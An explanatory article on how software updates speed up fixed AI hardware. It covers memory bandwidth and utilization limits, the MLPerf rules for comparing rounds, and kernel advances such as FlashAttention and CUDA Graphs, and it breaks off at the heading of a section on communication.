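# Software-only speedups on fixed AI hardware, from MLPerf rounds to library releases

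## Why the same chip can run at different speeds

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for neural network arithmetic. The main examples are NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The hardware stays the same after a chip ships, but its software keeps changing, and the chip often runs the same work much faster a year or two later. The software-only speedup is the new speed divided by the old speed when the workload, chip model and number of chips stay the same. Such a gain is possible only if some of the chip's capacity was being wasted before, and usually much of it was.

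### Arithmetic, memory traffic and waiting

A large language model consists mostly of big matrices of numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the chip multiplies by one matrix after another. During training, the chip runs a large batch of tokens forward through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Generating text needs only the forward pass. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, then produces the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each new token.

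All those numbers sit in memory next to the processing cores. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H100, a data-center GPU it announced in 2022. The chip does its arithmetic in 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with four Tensor Cores, which are units specialized for multiplying small blocks of matrices. An operation therefore takes at least as long as its arithmetic or its memory transfers, whichever is slower.

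Whether arithmetic or data movement limits a chip's speed depends on how many operations the chip performs per byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calculates this ratio for a small layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 512 tokens in the batch, the chip does 315 operations per byte, and arithmetic is the limit. With a single token, it does one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for weights to arrive. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues, estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 at about 298 tokens, for large matrices in the 16-bit number format BF16.

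Training batches sit far above that line, while generation for a single user sits far below it. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters in BF16 fills 16 GB. An H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read those weights once, so it cannot produce more than about 209 tokens per second for that user, however fast its arithmetic units are. At that rate, it uses about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. The actual speed is a little lower because each step also has to read the stored attention state of all the earlier tokens (the KV cache), as *How fast can an LLM go?* explains.

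The chip spends the remaining time waiting for other chips or for the host processor, the ordinary CPU that issues the GPU's instructions. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it over many, and the chips must exchange partial results before they can continue. The links between chips are slower than memory. NVIDIA's NVLink moves 900 GB per second between H100s in a server, about a quarter of the memory bandwidth, and the network between servers is slower still. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead of one common way of splitting a model at roughly 10–15% on 64 GPUs. It also says that network congestion can slow a 512-GPU job two- to threefold if the scheduler places it on randomly chosen servers, even though the chips and training code are the same.

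The host affects speed because GPUs are much faster than the Python code that controls them. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, measured Python at 32 million additions per second on one machine. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, can do 9.75 million operations in the time Python takes for one. Frameworks hide most of this gap by letting the host queue work while the GPU is still busy. This works when each piece of work is large, but the GPU can finish small pieces faster than the host can queue new ones, which leaves it idle.

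Good software can also save time by having the chip fetch the next block of data while it multiplies the current one. The total time then approaches that of the longer task instead of the sum of both. Austin and colleagues point out that the sum is never more than twice the longer task, so even perfect overlap can at most double the speed if neither task gets shorter.

### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

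When a researcher multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, a framework for describing models in Python code, Python looks up what multiplication means for these objects. PyTorch then checks the matrices' number format, which device holds them and whether training will need their gradients, and calls a library. A library is a maintained collection of kernels or communication routines, and a kernel is a small program that runs one operation, or several combined, on the accelerator.

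NVIDIA chips use the CUDA platform, which includes cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for attention, convolution and other standard neural-network operations, and NCCL for communication between chips. AMD's *What is ROCm?* and *ROCm libraries* (2025) describe ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source counterpart, which includes HIP for programming, rocBLAS and hipBLASLt for matrix multiplication, MIOpen for neural-network operations, and RCCL for communication.

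Much of the variation in speed comes from the library call. cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication because no single way of dividing the work suits every matrix shape. NVIDIA's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates* describes the recommender system that the library uses to choose a kernel. NVIDIA trained it on measured timings to predict the fastest kernel for a given shape. In NVIDIA's example, it reached 93% of the best available speed on average. For some shapes, it picks a slow kernel even though the library contains a faster one.

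The chosen kernel cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles, often 256 by 128 numbers. The GPU assigns each tile to a group of threads and places the group on an SM. The SM then works along the dimension that the two input matrices share, loading a strip of each, feeding the strips to its Tensor Cores and adding the products to a running total. When it reaches the end, it writes the finished tile to memory.

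Under this scheme, a slightly larger multiplication can take about twice as long. An A100 has 108 SMs. In an example from NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, a multiplication whose output has 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns makes exactly 108 large tiles, so every SM gets one and they all finish together. Widening the output to 1,544 columns adds only half a percent to the work but raises the count to 117 tiles. The nine extra tiles need a second round, which leaves 99 SMs idle and roughly doubles the time. A kernel with a different tile shape can avoid much of that loss on the same chip.

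Some gains come from lifting a restriction in the library. Before version 11.0, cuBLAS could use the Tensor Cores for 16-bit numbers only if the matrix dimensions were multiples of eight; other shapes ran on slower circuits. Version 11.0 removed the requirement, and on the V100, a chip from 2017, multiplications whose inner dimension was not a multiple of eight became two to four times faster. A library can also lose much of a chip's speed by choosing the wrong kernel. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*, reports that the library ran the same small-tile kernel for every size of one batched 32-bit operation, from 256 to 8,192. That kernel kept the relevant arithmetic units about 40% busy, while on a sibling card the same library file switched to larger tiles and reached 73%. CloudRift's *Surfacing a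 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* describes a kernel that an engineer wrote by hand for the 5090 as a learning exercise, which ran this operation 50–60% faster than NVIDIA's library. This is a niche case, since large models rarely run in 32-bit arithmetic.

A compiler may also sit between the framework and the kernels. In its default mode, PyTorch runs operations one by one, and each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its result back, even if the next kernel needs that result immediately. A compiler processes a whole stretch of the model at once, so it can generate a single kernel that does several operations while the data stays on the chip. This is called operator fusion, and Horace He ranks it as the most important thing a deep learning compiler does. His example applies cosine twice to a list of numbers. Fusion reduces the memory operations from two reads and two writes to one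 of each, and halves the running time.

Fusion helps because the small operations between the big multiplications take far more time than their share of the arithmetic would suggest. In BERT, an early language model, they account for 0.2% of the arithmetic, but normalization runs at 1/250 of the rate of the matrix multiplications and simple elementwise operations at 1/700. Compilers can also reduce overhead on the host processor by working out the sequence of kernels once, instead of having Python do it at every step. The person introducing He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* credited PyTorch's compiler with making models two to four times faster with one added line of code. That was an introductory remark, not a measurement, and a model that already spends its time in large multiplications has much less to gain.

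### Peak throughput and utilization

Measuring how much of a chip's capacity goes unused requires knowing its peak throughput, which is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format, according to its specification. For the H100 in BF16, the page *peak FLOPS* calculates this as 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), based on 528 Tensor Cores each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick at 1.83 billion ticks per second.

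NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s with an asterisk because that figure assumes structured sparsity, which lets the hardware skip half the multiplications when the weights have zeros in a prescribed pattern. When it announced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave both the dense and sparse figures, as rounded estimates of 1,000 and 2,000 TFLOP/s. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the right figure here is 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing by 1,979 instead would give half the true utilization.

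Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic that the model requires per second, divided by the peak throughput of the chips running it. For the training of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual formula is:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which estimated training compute at about six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more of the same size, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives. One computes how the error depends on the weights, and the other computes how it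 depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs.

The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, because that work involves no parameters. The omitted work is small at ordinary text lengths. By the textbook's estimate, it equals the rest of the computation only when the context length in tokens reaches eight times the model's width, or around 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,000.

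*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that MFU for a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 on 128 H100s. This increased the useful work each chip did from about 336 trillion to about 534 trillion operations per second. The model has 175 billion parameters, so training on one token takes 1.05 trillion operations, and each chip's speed rose from roughly 320 to roughly 509 tokens per second.

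MFU figures from different sources are not always comparable. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for the number format in use, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the BF16 peak for every chip. The H100's peak in the 8-bit format FP8 is twice its BF16 peak, so an FP8 run would have twice the MFU under the second convention. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" in monitoring tools, which is roughly the share of time during which any kernel is running. A chip waiting on its memory can show 100% GPU utilization and a very low MFU.

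Low utilization is still common on current hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, whose dense BF16 peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s. That is about 470 trillion useful operations per second per chip, fewer than the older H100 achieved at 54%. This comparison isn't enough to judge the B300, because the models are very different and Beam activates only some of its parameters for each token, which tends to make high utilization harder. But it does show that buyers can learn little from peak throughput alone.

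### The most that software can add

Utilization also limits future gains. If the model, the number of chips and the number format stay the same, tokens per second in the formula is exactly proportional to MFU. Because MFU cannot pass 100%, software can speed up a chip at utilization u by at most a factor of 1/u. That limit is 2.9 at 34% utilization, 1.9 at 54%, and 4.8 at Beam's 21%.

Austin and colleagues note that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak in practice. A run at 34% of peak could therefore become at most about 2.4 times as fast, and a run at 54% about 1.5 times as fast.

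The bound holds only while the arithmetic per token stays the same. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the H100's peak and so raises the limit, and a change to the model can reduce the operations each token needs. Avoiding recomputation, however, gives a real speedup that stays within 1/u. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again on the backward pass, and MFU does not count the repeated work. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chip does eight operations per parameter for every six that count, so MFU cannot exceed 75% even with every Tensor Core busy.

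For text generation, the ceiling is correct but nearly useless. The single-user example above ran at about 0.34% of peak (counting two operations per parameter, as there is no backward pass), so the ceiling would allow a speedup of almost 300 times. No kernel can deliver that, because the chip must read the weights from memory for every token. Processing many users' tokens together gets around this limit, because one read of the weights serves all of them.

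Measuring how much closer chips get to these ceilings over time requires results for the same chip on the same work at two dates. MLPerf is a suite of AI benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit results for set training and inference workloads in dated rounds, under rules that hold much of the work fixed. The same chip often appears in a later round with newer software, and comparing the two results can give a software-only speedup.

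## What MLPerf holds fixed between rounds, and what it lets change

An MLPerf Training score is the number of minutes a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. The runs are short because they cover only part of a real training run. In November 2023, NVIDIA finished the GPT-3 benchmark in 3.92 minutes on 10,752 H100s. NVIDIA estimated that the same machine would have needed eight days to train the full model on 3.7 trillion tokens.

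The score is a time, not a number of examples per second, because higher throughput can make training slower, as Mattson and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*. A larger batch gives each chip more work at once, for instance, but the model may then need more examples to learn as much. Leaving aside the pauses to test the model, the score combines two quantities:

time to train ≈ examples needed to reach the target / examples processed per second

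Better kernels and faster communication shorten training time by raising throughput, the number of samples processed per second. Changing how the model learns alters the number of samples it needs to reach the target quality, and much of the MLPerf Training rulebook exists to prevent that.

### The rules for Training and Inference

For each benchmark, MLCommons publishes a reference implementation that fixes the model, the dataset and the quality target. Submitters may rewrite this code for their own chips. In the closed division, the rewritten model must be mathematically equivalent to the reference, as David Kanter put it in a 2021 talk about MLCommons. The open division permits other models and training methods, so its results are a poor measure of how fast a chip runs fixed work.

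Even closed submissions can adjust some hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. AMD lists three for the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark in Training v5.1: the batch size, the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. The choices must agree with reference convergence points, which record how quickly the reference code learns. Dell Technologies describes an automatic checker that compares each submission with these points to prevent an unfair advantage from unusually fast learning. If a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference did with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts its time to match the expected number of passes.

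Chance also affects training time, because training starts from random parameters and shuffled data. Submitters therefore repeat each benchmark, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. Mattson and colleagues required five or ten runs, depending on the benchmark. In Training v3.0, the minimum ranged from 40 runs for medical image segmentation to three for the large language model, which leaves one run after the fastest and slowest are dropped.

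Random variation in training doesn't affect inference results, because the model is already trained. A standard program called LoadGen sends requests to the system and records its performance. The offline scenario has no response-time limit, the server scenario has one, and the interactive scenario has a stricter one. MLCommons also sets a minimum accuracy, often 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's. Under the MLCommons submission rules, submitters must complete one performance run per scenario, plus compliance tests for most benchmarks, and the organizers release the random seeds for LoadGen only a week before the deadline.

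Submitters in the closed Inference division may convert the model to a format with fewer bits. According to Dell Technologies, they may calibrate that conversion on sample data but may not retrain the model. They also may not use pruned models, which have some parameters removed, according to Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf*.

### Review by competitors

A submission includes the benchmark code, the scripts that run it, the log of every run and a description of the system. The description lists the accelerator, the number of chips, the host processor, the memory, the network, the framework and the versions of libraries such as cuDNN and cuBLAS. Anyone comparing two rounds can therefore look up much of what changed.

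The reviewers are mostly the other submitters. Each submitter must examine at least one rival's entry, and anyone who objects must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the submitters vote, with one vote per organization. The committee may waive problems worth less than 2% of performance, so a published score can contain a small known error. After publication, a formal objection is allowed only if fixing the error would cut the result by more than 5%.

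During review, submitters can also improve their results by adopting hyperparameters from a competitor's entry and rerunning, provided they declare it before the final deadline. This is called hyperparameter borrowing. After review, the code and logs become public. AMD also publishes software containers for its v6.0 entries, with instructions for repeating the ten-run Llama 2 70B result. A lab that kept its old server could run containers from two rounds on the same machine, which would be better evidence of a software gain than any pair of published scores.

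MLCommons sorts results by whether customers can get the system. An "available" system uses hardware that people can buy or rent, and software that is either public or in a beta whose optimizations the vendor will include in an official release. A "preview" system must become available by the next round or within 140 days, whichever is later, and may run unreleased software that new hardware needs. The third category, "research, development or internal," covers experimental equipment.

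A chip's first result is often a preview. If the submitter does not later submit an available system that performs at least as well, allowing for noise, MLCommons marks the preview invalid. Submitters can also withdraw results before publication. The pairs of results left to compare are therefore more likely to show a gain than a random sample of software updates.

The main structure of the rules has changed little in recent years, but the wording has shifted. In late 2024, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* described the closed division as requiring the same model as the reference and the same optimizer, the procedure that turns calculated errors into parameter updates. A later version, which lists benchmarks up to Training v5.0, mentions only the model. The detailed rules for each benchmark remain authoritative, so comparing an old result with a new one requires checking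 the rules for both rounds.

### How much of a gain could be noise

Averaging does not remove all the random variation. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* estimates the remaining variation at "very roughly" ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others.

A speedup compares two noisy results, so its error is larger than that of either result. In an unlucky case, where the old result is 5% too slow and the new one 5% too fast, identical systems would appear to differ by 1.05/0.95, or about 10.5%. If the two errors are independent, they typically combine to about 7%, or about 3.5% for imaging benchmarks.

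By this standard, some reported gains are too small to confirm from the scores. In Training v3.1, for example, NVIDIA credited cuDNN improvements with up to 3% more throughput on RetinaNet, an object-detection model. That gain may still be real, because engineers can time individual training steps directly, without the random variation in how many steps the model needs.

NVIDIA's GPT-3 gain in the same round is harder to distinguish from noise. Time to train fell by about 10% between v3.0 and v3.1 at both 512 and 768 GPUs. Either result alone would be close to the noise margin, but together they are stronger evidence of a real speedup. NVIDIA had earlier reported that software made a single eight-GPU H100 server up to 17% faster in six months. That exceeds the margin, but it is the largest gain among several benchmarks, and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the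 true gain.

### Results that look alike

The most obvious way to misread a speedup between rounds is to overlook a change in the number of chips. In June 2023, NVIDIA's best GPT-3 time was 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s. Five months later it was 3.92 minutes, 2.8 times faster, but on three times as many H100s (10,752). Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives about 39,100 GPU-minutes for the first run and 42,100 for the second, so the second run used 8% more chip time. NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* attributes the later record in part to the larger number of chips.

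Yet the runs on 512 and 768 GPUs indicate that the software had improved. The larger cluster lost more to its size than it gained from the better software, because each chip in a bigger cluster gets a smaller share of the work and spends more of its time on communication. The next GPT-3 record, set on 11,616 H100s in Training v4.0, also came from scale. In *Scaling to New Heights*, Salvator compares it with the original 3,584-chip run and attributes more than triple the performance to more than triple the chips.

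Dividing by the number of chips does not solve this. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of submitters' statements from June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave reports training DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling, but each chip in the larger cluster did about 31% less useful work per minute. Someone comparing a small run from one year with a large run from the next could mistake that loss for worse software, or miss a real gain.

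Per-chip speed is also not an official MLPerf metric. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* permit derived figures if the writer explains their basis and does not present them as official, and they require writers to disclose differences in chip count when comparing results. Per-chip figures are safest when the counts match. NVIDIA (2026) used 1,024 GPUs of each type when it compared its new Vera Rubin chips with GB300s in Training v6.1, the November 2026 round. The Vera Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, and the GB300s took 8.03 minutes. That comparison was between hardware, but matching chip counts also works for comparing software.

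NVIDIA also reran some of its v6.1 benchmarks on a newer software stack and got shorter times. Reruns like these can isolate the effect of a software update within weeks. But no rival has reviewed them, and MLCommons requires the label "unverified" and a warning that the method may not follow the specification.

Hyperparameters can produce much larger changes than any of this. In the open division of v6.0, HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of GB300s in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up cut that to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size brought it to 50. The time fell because the model learned more efficiently and needed far fewer examples to reach the target. Closed submissions have much less room for such changes, but the batch size can still differ between rounds, and it affects both numbers in the formula.

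MLPerf can also change a test without changing its label. "Object detection (light weight)" once meant training a model called SSD to 23% accuracy on one image collection, and later meant training RetinaNet to 34% on another. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the large language model test switched from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B in Training v5.0. The H100's GPT-3 series therefore ends with v4.1. MLCommons keeps a table of compatible versions and forbids comparisons between versions that the table doesn't list as compatible.

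Comparing MLPerf Inference results between rounds requires matching the scenario as well as the model. In Inference v5.0, MLCommons added an interactive Llama 2 70B test with tighter response limits than the existing server test (AIwire, 2025). If a chip serves fewer tokens per second in the new test, the lower rate doesn't mean the chip has slowed down. NVIDIA's latest serving results, reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), come from MLPerf Endpoints, a separate suite whose scores cannot extend a series of Inference results.

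The submitter, server and power supply can affect results even when the chips have the same name. AMD says its partners' v6.0 results on two Llama benchmarks were within 6% of its own. That is close, but a 6% difference is about as large as some of the software gains people want to measure. A different host processor could also change the result if the GPUs spend time waiting for it.

Power is harder to check. KRAI, a benchmarking company, compared two NVIDIA Hopper systems, the GH200 and the H200, at equal GPU counts in v6.0. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30–35% longer on the GH200. KRAI observed the GH200 drawing about 510 watts and the H200 about 700, and concluded that this largely explained the gap. MLPerf's system description does not require a power limit. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for Inference notes that its power tests validate only the full system's consumption, not a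 chip's configured limit.

The number format may also change between rounds, along with the hardware and software. AMD reported a 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B between Training v5.0 and v6.0, but the first result used the MI300X with 8-bit numbers and the second used the newer MI355X with 4-bit numbers. The two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the chip, the format or the software.

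### The first documented case

Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries from MLPerf's first two Training rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, on the benchmarks common to both. With the same underlying hardware, results improved by 1.3 times on average. That gain is much larger than the noise, and it didn't come from adding chips, because the entries in both rounds used 16.

Two rule changes bias the figure in opposite directions. MLCommons had raised quality targets, so the newer systems had to train their models further. Taken alone, this change means that 1.3 understates how much faster the systems ran. But v0.6 also allowed an optimizer called LARS, which adjusts the size of the updates separately for each layer and helps a model learn from very large batches. Any benefit from LARS comes partly from changing the training method rather than from running it more efficiently on the chips.

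LARS probably mattered less at 16 chips than in the largest clusters, which need enormous batches to keep every chip busy, but the average does not isolate its contribution. The case is good evidence that the same hardware could deliver results faster after the software and rules were updated, but weaker evidence that software alone made it exactly 1.3 times faster. Kanter reported a larger gain over a longer period, up to 2.1 times on identical hardware from v0.5 to v0.7, but that figure is the maximum, not the average, and some accuracy targets also rose between those rounds.

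### A test for a software-only speedup

A gain between two MLPerf results counts as software-only if it passes these checks:

1. The model, dataset and quality target are the same, and MLCommons treats the two versions as compatible. For Inference, the scenario and response limits also match.
2. Both results use the same chip model and the same number of chips, preferably from one submitter with the same host and power limit.
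3. The optimizer, batch size and other hyperparameters have not changed. If they have, the logs must show that the model needed about as many examples to reach the target. Any change of number format needs separate mention.
4. Both results went through MLPerf review. A rerun can support the case if it carries the "unverified" label.
5. A gain in time to train exceeds about 10%, or 5% for imaging. A smaller one needs support from several chip counts or from direct measurements of throughput.

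If the public record cannot settle the second or third check, "same-chip speedup" is the safer name.

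## Where training speedups come from: kernels, fusion, communication and idle time

When NVIDIA submits a faster MLPerf result on a chip it has submitted before, it usually publishes a post attributing parts of the gain to particular changes. MLPerf's reviewers check the scores but not the posts, so the breakdowns are NVIDIA's own claims. They are still the best public record of where software speedups come from, because NVIDIA names the mechanisms and often gives percentages for their effects.

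### Faster multiplications and fewer conversions

Large matrix multiplications do most of the arithmetic in training, but most of the waste is elsewhere. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that well-optimized ones reach 80–90% of an A100's peak throughput. The remaining gains in matrix multiplication come mostly from choosing a better kernel for each matrix shape and rewriting kernels for new chips.

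In the six months between MLPerf Training v2.1 and v3.0, NVIDIA improved the rules by which cuBLAS picks a kernel on the H100. It also added kernels that apply GELU, a simple function that follows many of BERT's multiplications, before the result goes back to memory. Together these changes made BERT training 5% faster. New cuDNN convolution kernels that made better use of the H100's Tensor Cores sped up the image classifier ResNet-50 by 5% and RetinaNet by up to 7.5%. In the next round, NVIDIA reported further cuDNN gains of up to 7% on benchmarks such as ResNet-50.

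Converting numbers between formats also takes time. In the earlier RetinaNet entry, PyTorch stored the parameters in 32 bits and converted them to 16 bits whenever a multiplication needed them. NVIDIA moved the 32-bit copy into the optimizer and gave the model a 16-bit copy it could use directly. Training became 10% faster, although the multiplications ran in the same format as before.

### FlashAttention: fusion taken furthest

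Fusing operations reduces memory reads and writes, and attention does more of these than almost any other part of a language model. Attention compares each token's query, a short list of numbers, with the keys of other tokens. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the tokens' values. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads. In GPT-2, each query, key and value in a head has 64 numbers, but a 1,024-token text produces a 1,024 by 1,024 table of scores for each head. A standard implementation writes that table to memory, reads it back for softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values.

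Ordinary fusion doesn't work here, because softmax needs the sum over a whole row before it can produce the first weight. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided the problem by handling the keys and values in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum (l) and a running weighted total of the values (O). It updates them after every block:

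m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the block)

l_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × l_old + sum of e^(score − m_new)

O_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × O_old + sum of e^(score − m_new) × value

When a larger score appears, the factor e^(m_old − m_new) rescales the earlier totals. The computation never holds the full table of scores in memory, and dividing O by l after the last block gives the same answer as standard attention, apart from rounding.

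FlashAttention recalculates the attention scores for the backward pass instead of storing them. In a test with GPT-2 medium on an A100, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

FlashAttention made the attention operation 5.7 times faster, but its effect on a whole training run depended heavily on the code it replaced. GPT-2 trained about three times faster than with common open-source implementations, while BERT-large trained only 15% faster than the MLPerf v1.1 record. The 15% figure is a better guide to what the kernel adds to already tuned software. NVIDIA soon adopted the idea, and its *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* reports that a fused attention kernel inspired by FlashAttention improved BERT's training time by 8%.

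The first version of FlashAttention still reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak, which Dao attributed to how it divided the work. It assigned one head of one text to each group of threads, so a batch of a few long texts could leave many of the 108 SMs idle. FlashAttention-2 also splits each text into parts. Within an SM, it divides the queries among the threads instead of the keys, so the threads don't have to exchange partial results. It also postpones some of the rescaling, because arithmetic outside matrix multiplication runs at a sixteenth of the Tensor Cores' rate. FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the first version and reached up to 73% of peak.

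Whole training runs gained much less, and the gain depended on context length. For a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on eight A100s, throughput per chip rose by 4% with a context of 2,000 tokens (from 189 to 196 TFLOP/s) and by 29% with 8,000 tokens (from 170 to 220), where attention takes a larger share of the time. The best run, of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, reached a reported MFU of 72%. That figure counts all the attention arithmetic, but a language model needs only about half of it because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Counting only that half would give roughly 60%.

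On the newer H100, the same code reached at most 335 TFLOP/s, about a third of the chip's peak, because it used none of the chip's new instructions. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the code to use them. Some groups of threads now only fetch data, while others only calculate. The kernel also alternates between two blocks, so the Tensor Cores can work on one while the other goes through softmax.

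Alternating helps because softmax needs exponentials, which the H100 calculates in a separate, slow unit. The chip can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With heads 128 numbers wide, attention does 512 matrix operations per exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. Doing one after the other would limit the Tensor Cores to about 67% of peak. FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of peak, in 16-bit arithmetic. *AutoKernel* (2026) cites a higher figure for the same kernel, 840 TFLOP/s or 85%.

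FlashAttention-3's forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2's on an H100, but users of NVIDIA's cuDNN, which already had an attention kernel tuned for the chip, stood to gain less. Shah and colleagues report a clear advantage over cuDNN only for medium and long sequences.

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made the imbalance worse. The B200 more than doubles the H100's peak in matrix arithmetic, but each SM still calculates only 16 exponentials per clock tick. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated that for a typical tile the multiplications and the exponentials each need 1,024 ticks. Without overlap, the Tensor Cores would be idle half the time. Their kernel therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on circuits that would otherwise be mostly idle. The polynomial is less accurate than the hardware's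 exponential, but rounding to 16 bits hides nearly all of the difference. The kernel also skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has grown enough to change the totals by a factor of more than 256, and it corrects for the skipped steps at the end.

The backward pass is limited instead by traffic to the SM's shared memory, which Zadouri and colleagues estimate takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. To reduce this traffic, FlashAttention-4 keeps more intermediate results in a new memory next to the Tensor Cores and pairs up groups of threads so that each loads only half of one input. The kernel reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak, and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13. According to the post announcing *FlashAttention-4*, NVIDIA has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, and the latest version of cuDNN performs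 about as well. cuDNN users can therefore get most of that gain by updating the library.

Later gains on the B200 have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. In the forward pass of ordinary language models, where each token attends only to earlier tokens, the kernel was 1.5% slower.

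### CUDA Graphs and the slow host

As kernels get faster, the host processor's delays take up a larger share of training time. CUDA Graphs reduces these delays by letting a program record a sequence of kernel launches once and then replay it with a single command. Synchronization, where the host has to wait for a result from the GPU before it knows what to launch next, interferes with this approach. It also slows training directly, because the host can't queue more work while it waits.

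The same fix can speed up training much more on a new chip than on an old one. For Training v2.1, NVIDIA removed more synchronizations from Mask R-CNN, a model that finds and outlines objects in images. This raised performance by 25–30% on 32 H100s but made little difference on A100s, because the slower GPU had usually given the host enough time to keep up. Six months later, the loss calculation was the only part of the model still outside the graph, and it took more than 40% of each training step because the host couldn't launch it fast enough. Recording the whole model in the graph raised throughput by more than 30%.

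Recording came later for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The number of tokens each expert gets depends on the router's output, so the host used to wait for that output before launching kernels of the right size. For Training v6.0 in June 2026, NVIDIA wrote kernels that read those sizes directly from GPU memory and reserved the memory in advance, which let it record an entire training step. Combined with new fused kernels, this gave a speedup of more than 8% on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 93% on the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model probably gained more because it gives the GPU less work per launch.

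Some host delays come from the way a program is built. On 128 H100s, the recommender system DLRMv2 trained 57% faster in v3.1 than in v3.0, though runs on 8 and 64 GPUs improved less. NVIDIA attributes the gain mainly to removing host bottlenecks, and most of that to a change in how it linked the CUDA runtime, the library through which a program sends commands to the GPU. Earlier entries linked the runtime dynamically, so the program loaded it as a separate file at startup. A dynamically linked runtime has to allow for code being loaded or unloaded at any moment, so it uses locks that make the host's threads wait for one another. NVIDIA instead linked the runtime statically, building it into the program, which made those locks unnecessary without changing any GPU kernels.

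The host also prepares data and scores the model during a run, and both can leave the GPUs idle. In MLPerf Training v2.1, NVIDIA made the scoring code for RetinaNet three times faster, which improved the whole run by about 60% on 160 servers. Removing that bottleneck let it use 256 servers, and it reports a total speedup of 2.3 times, but the gain beyond 60% came from adding chips.

### Communication and uneven work

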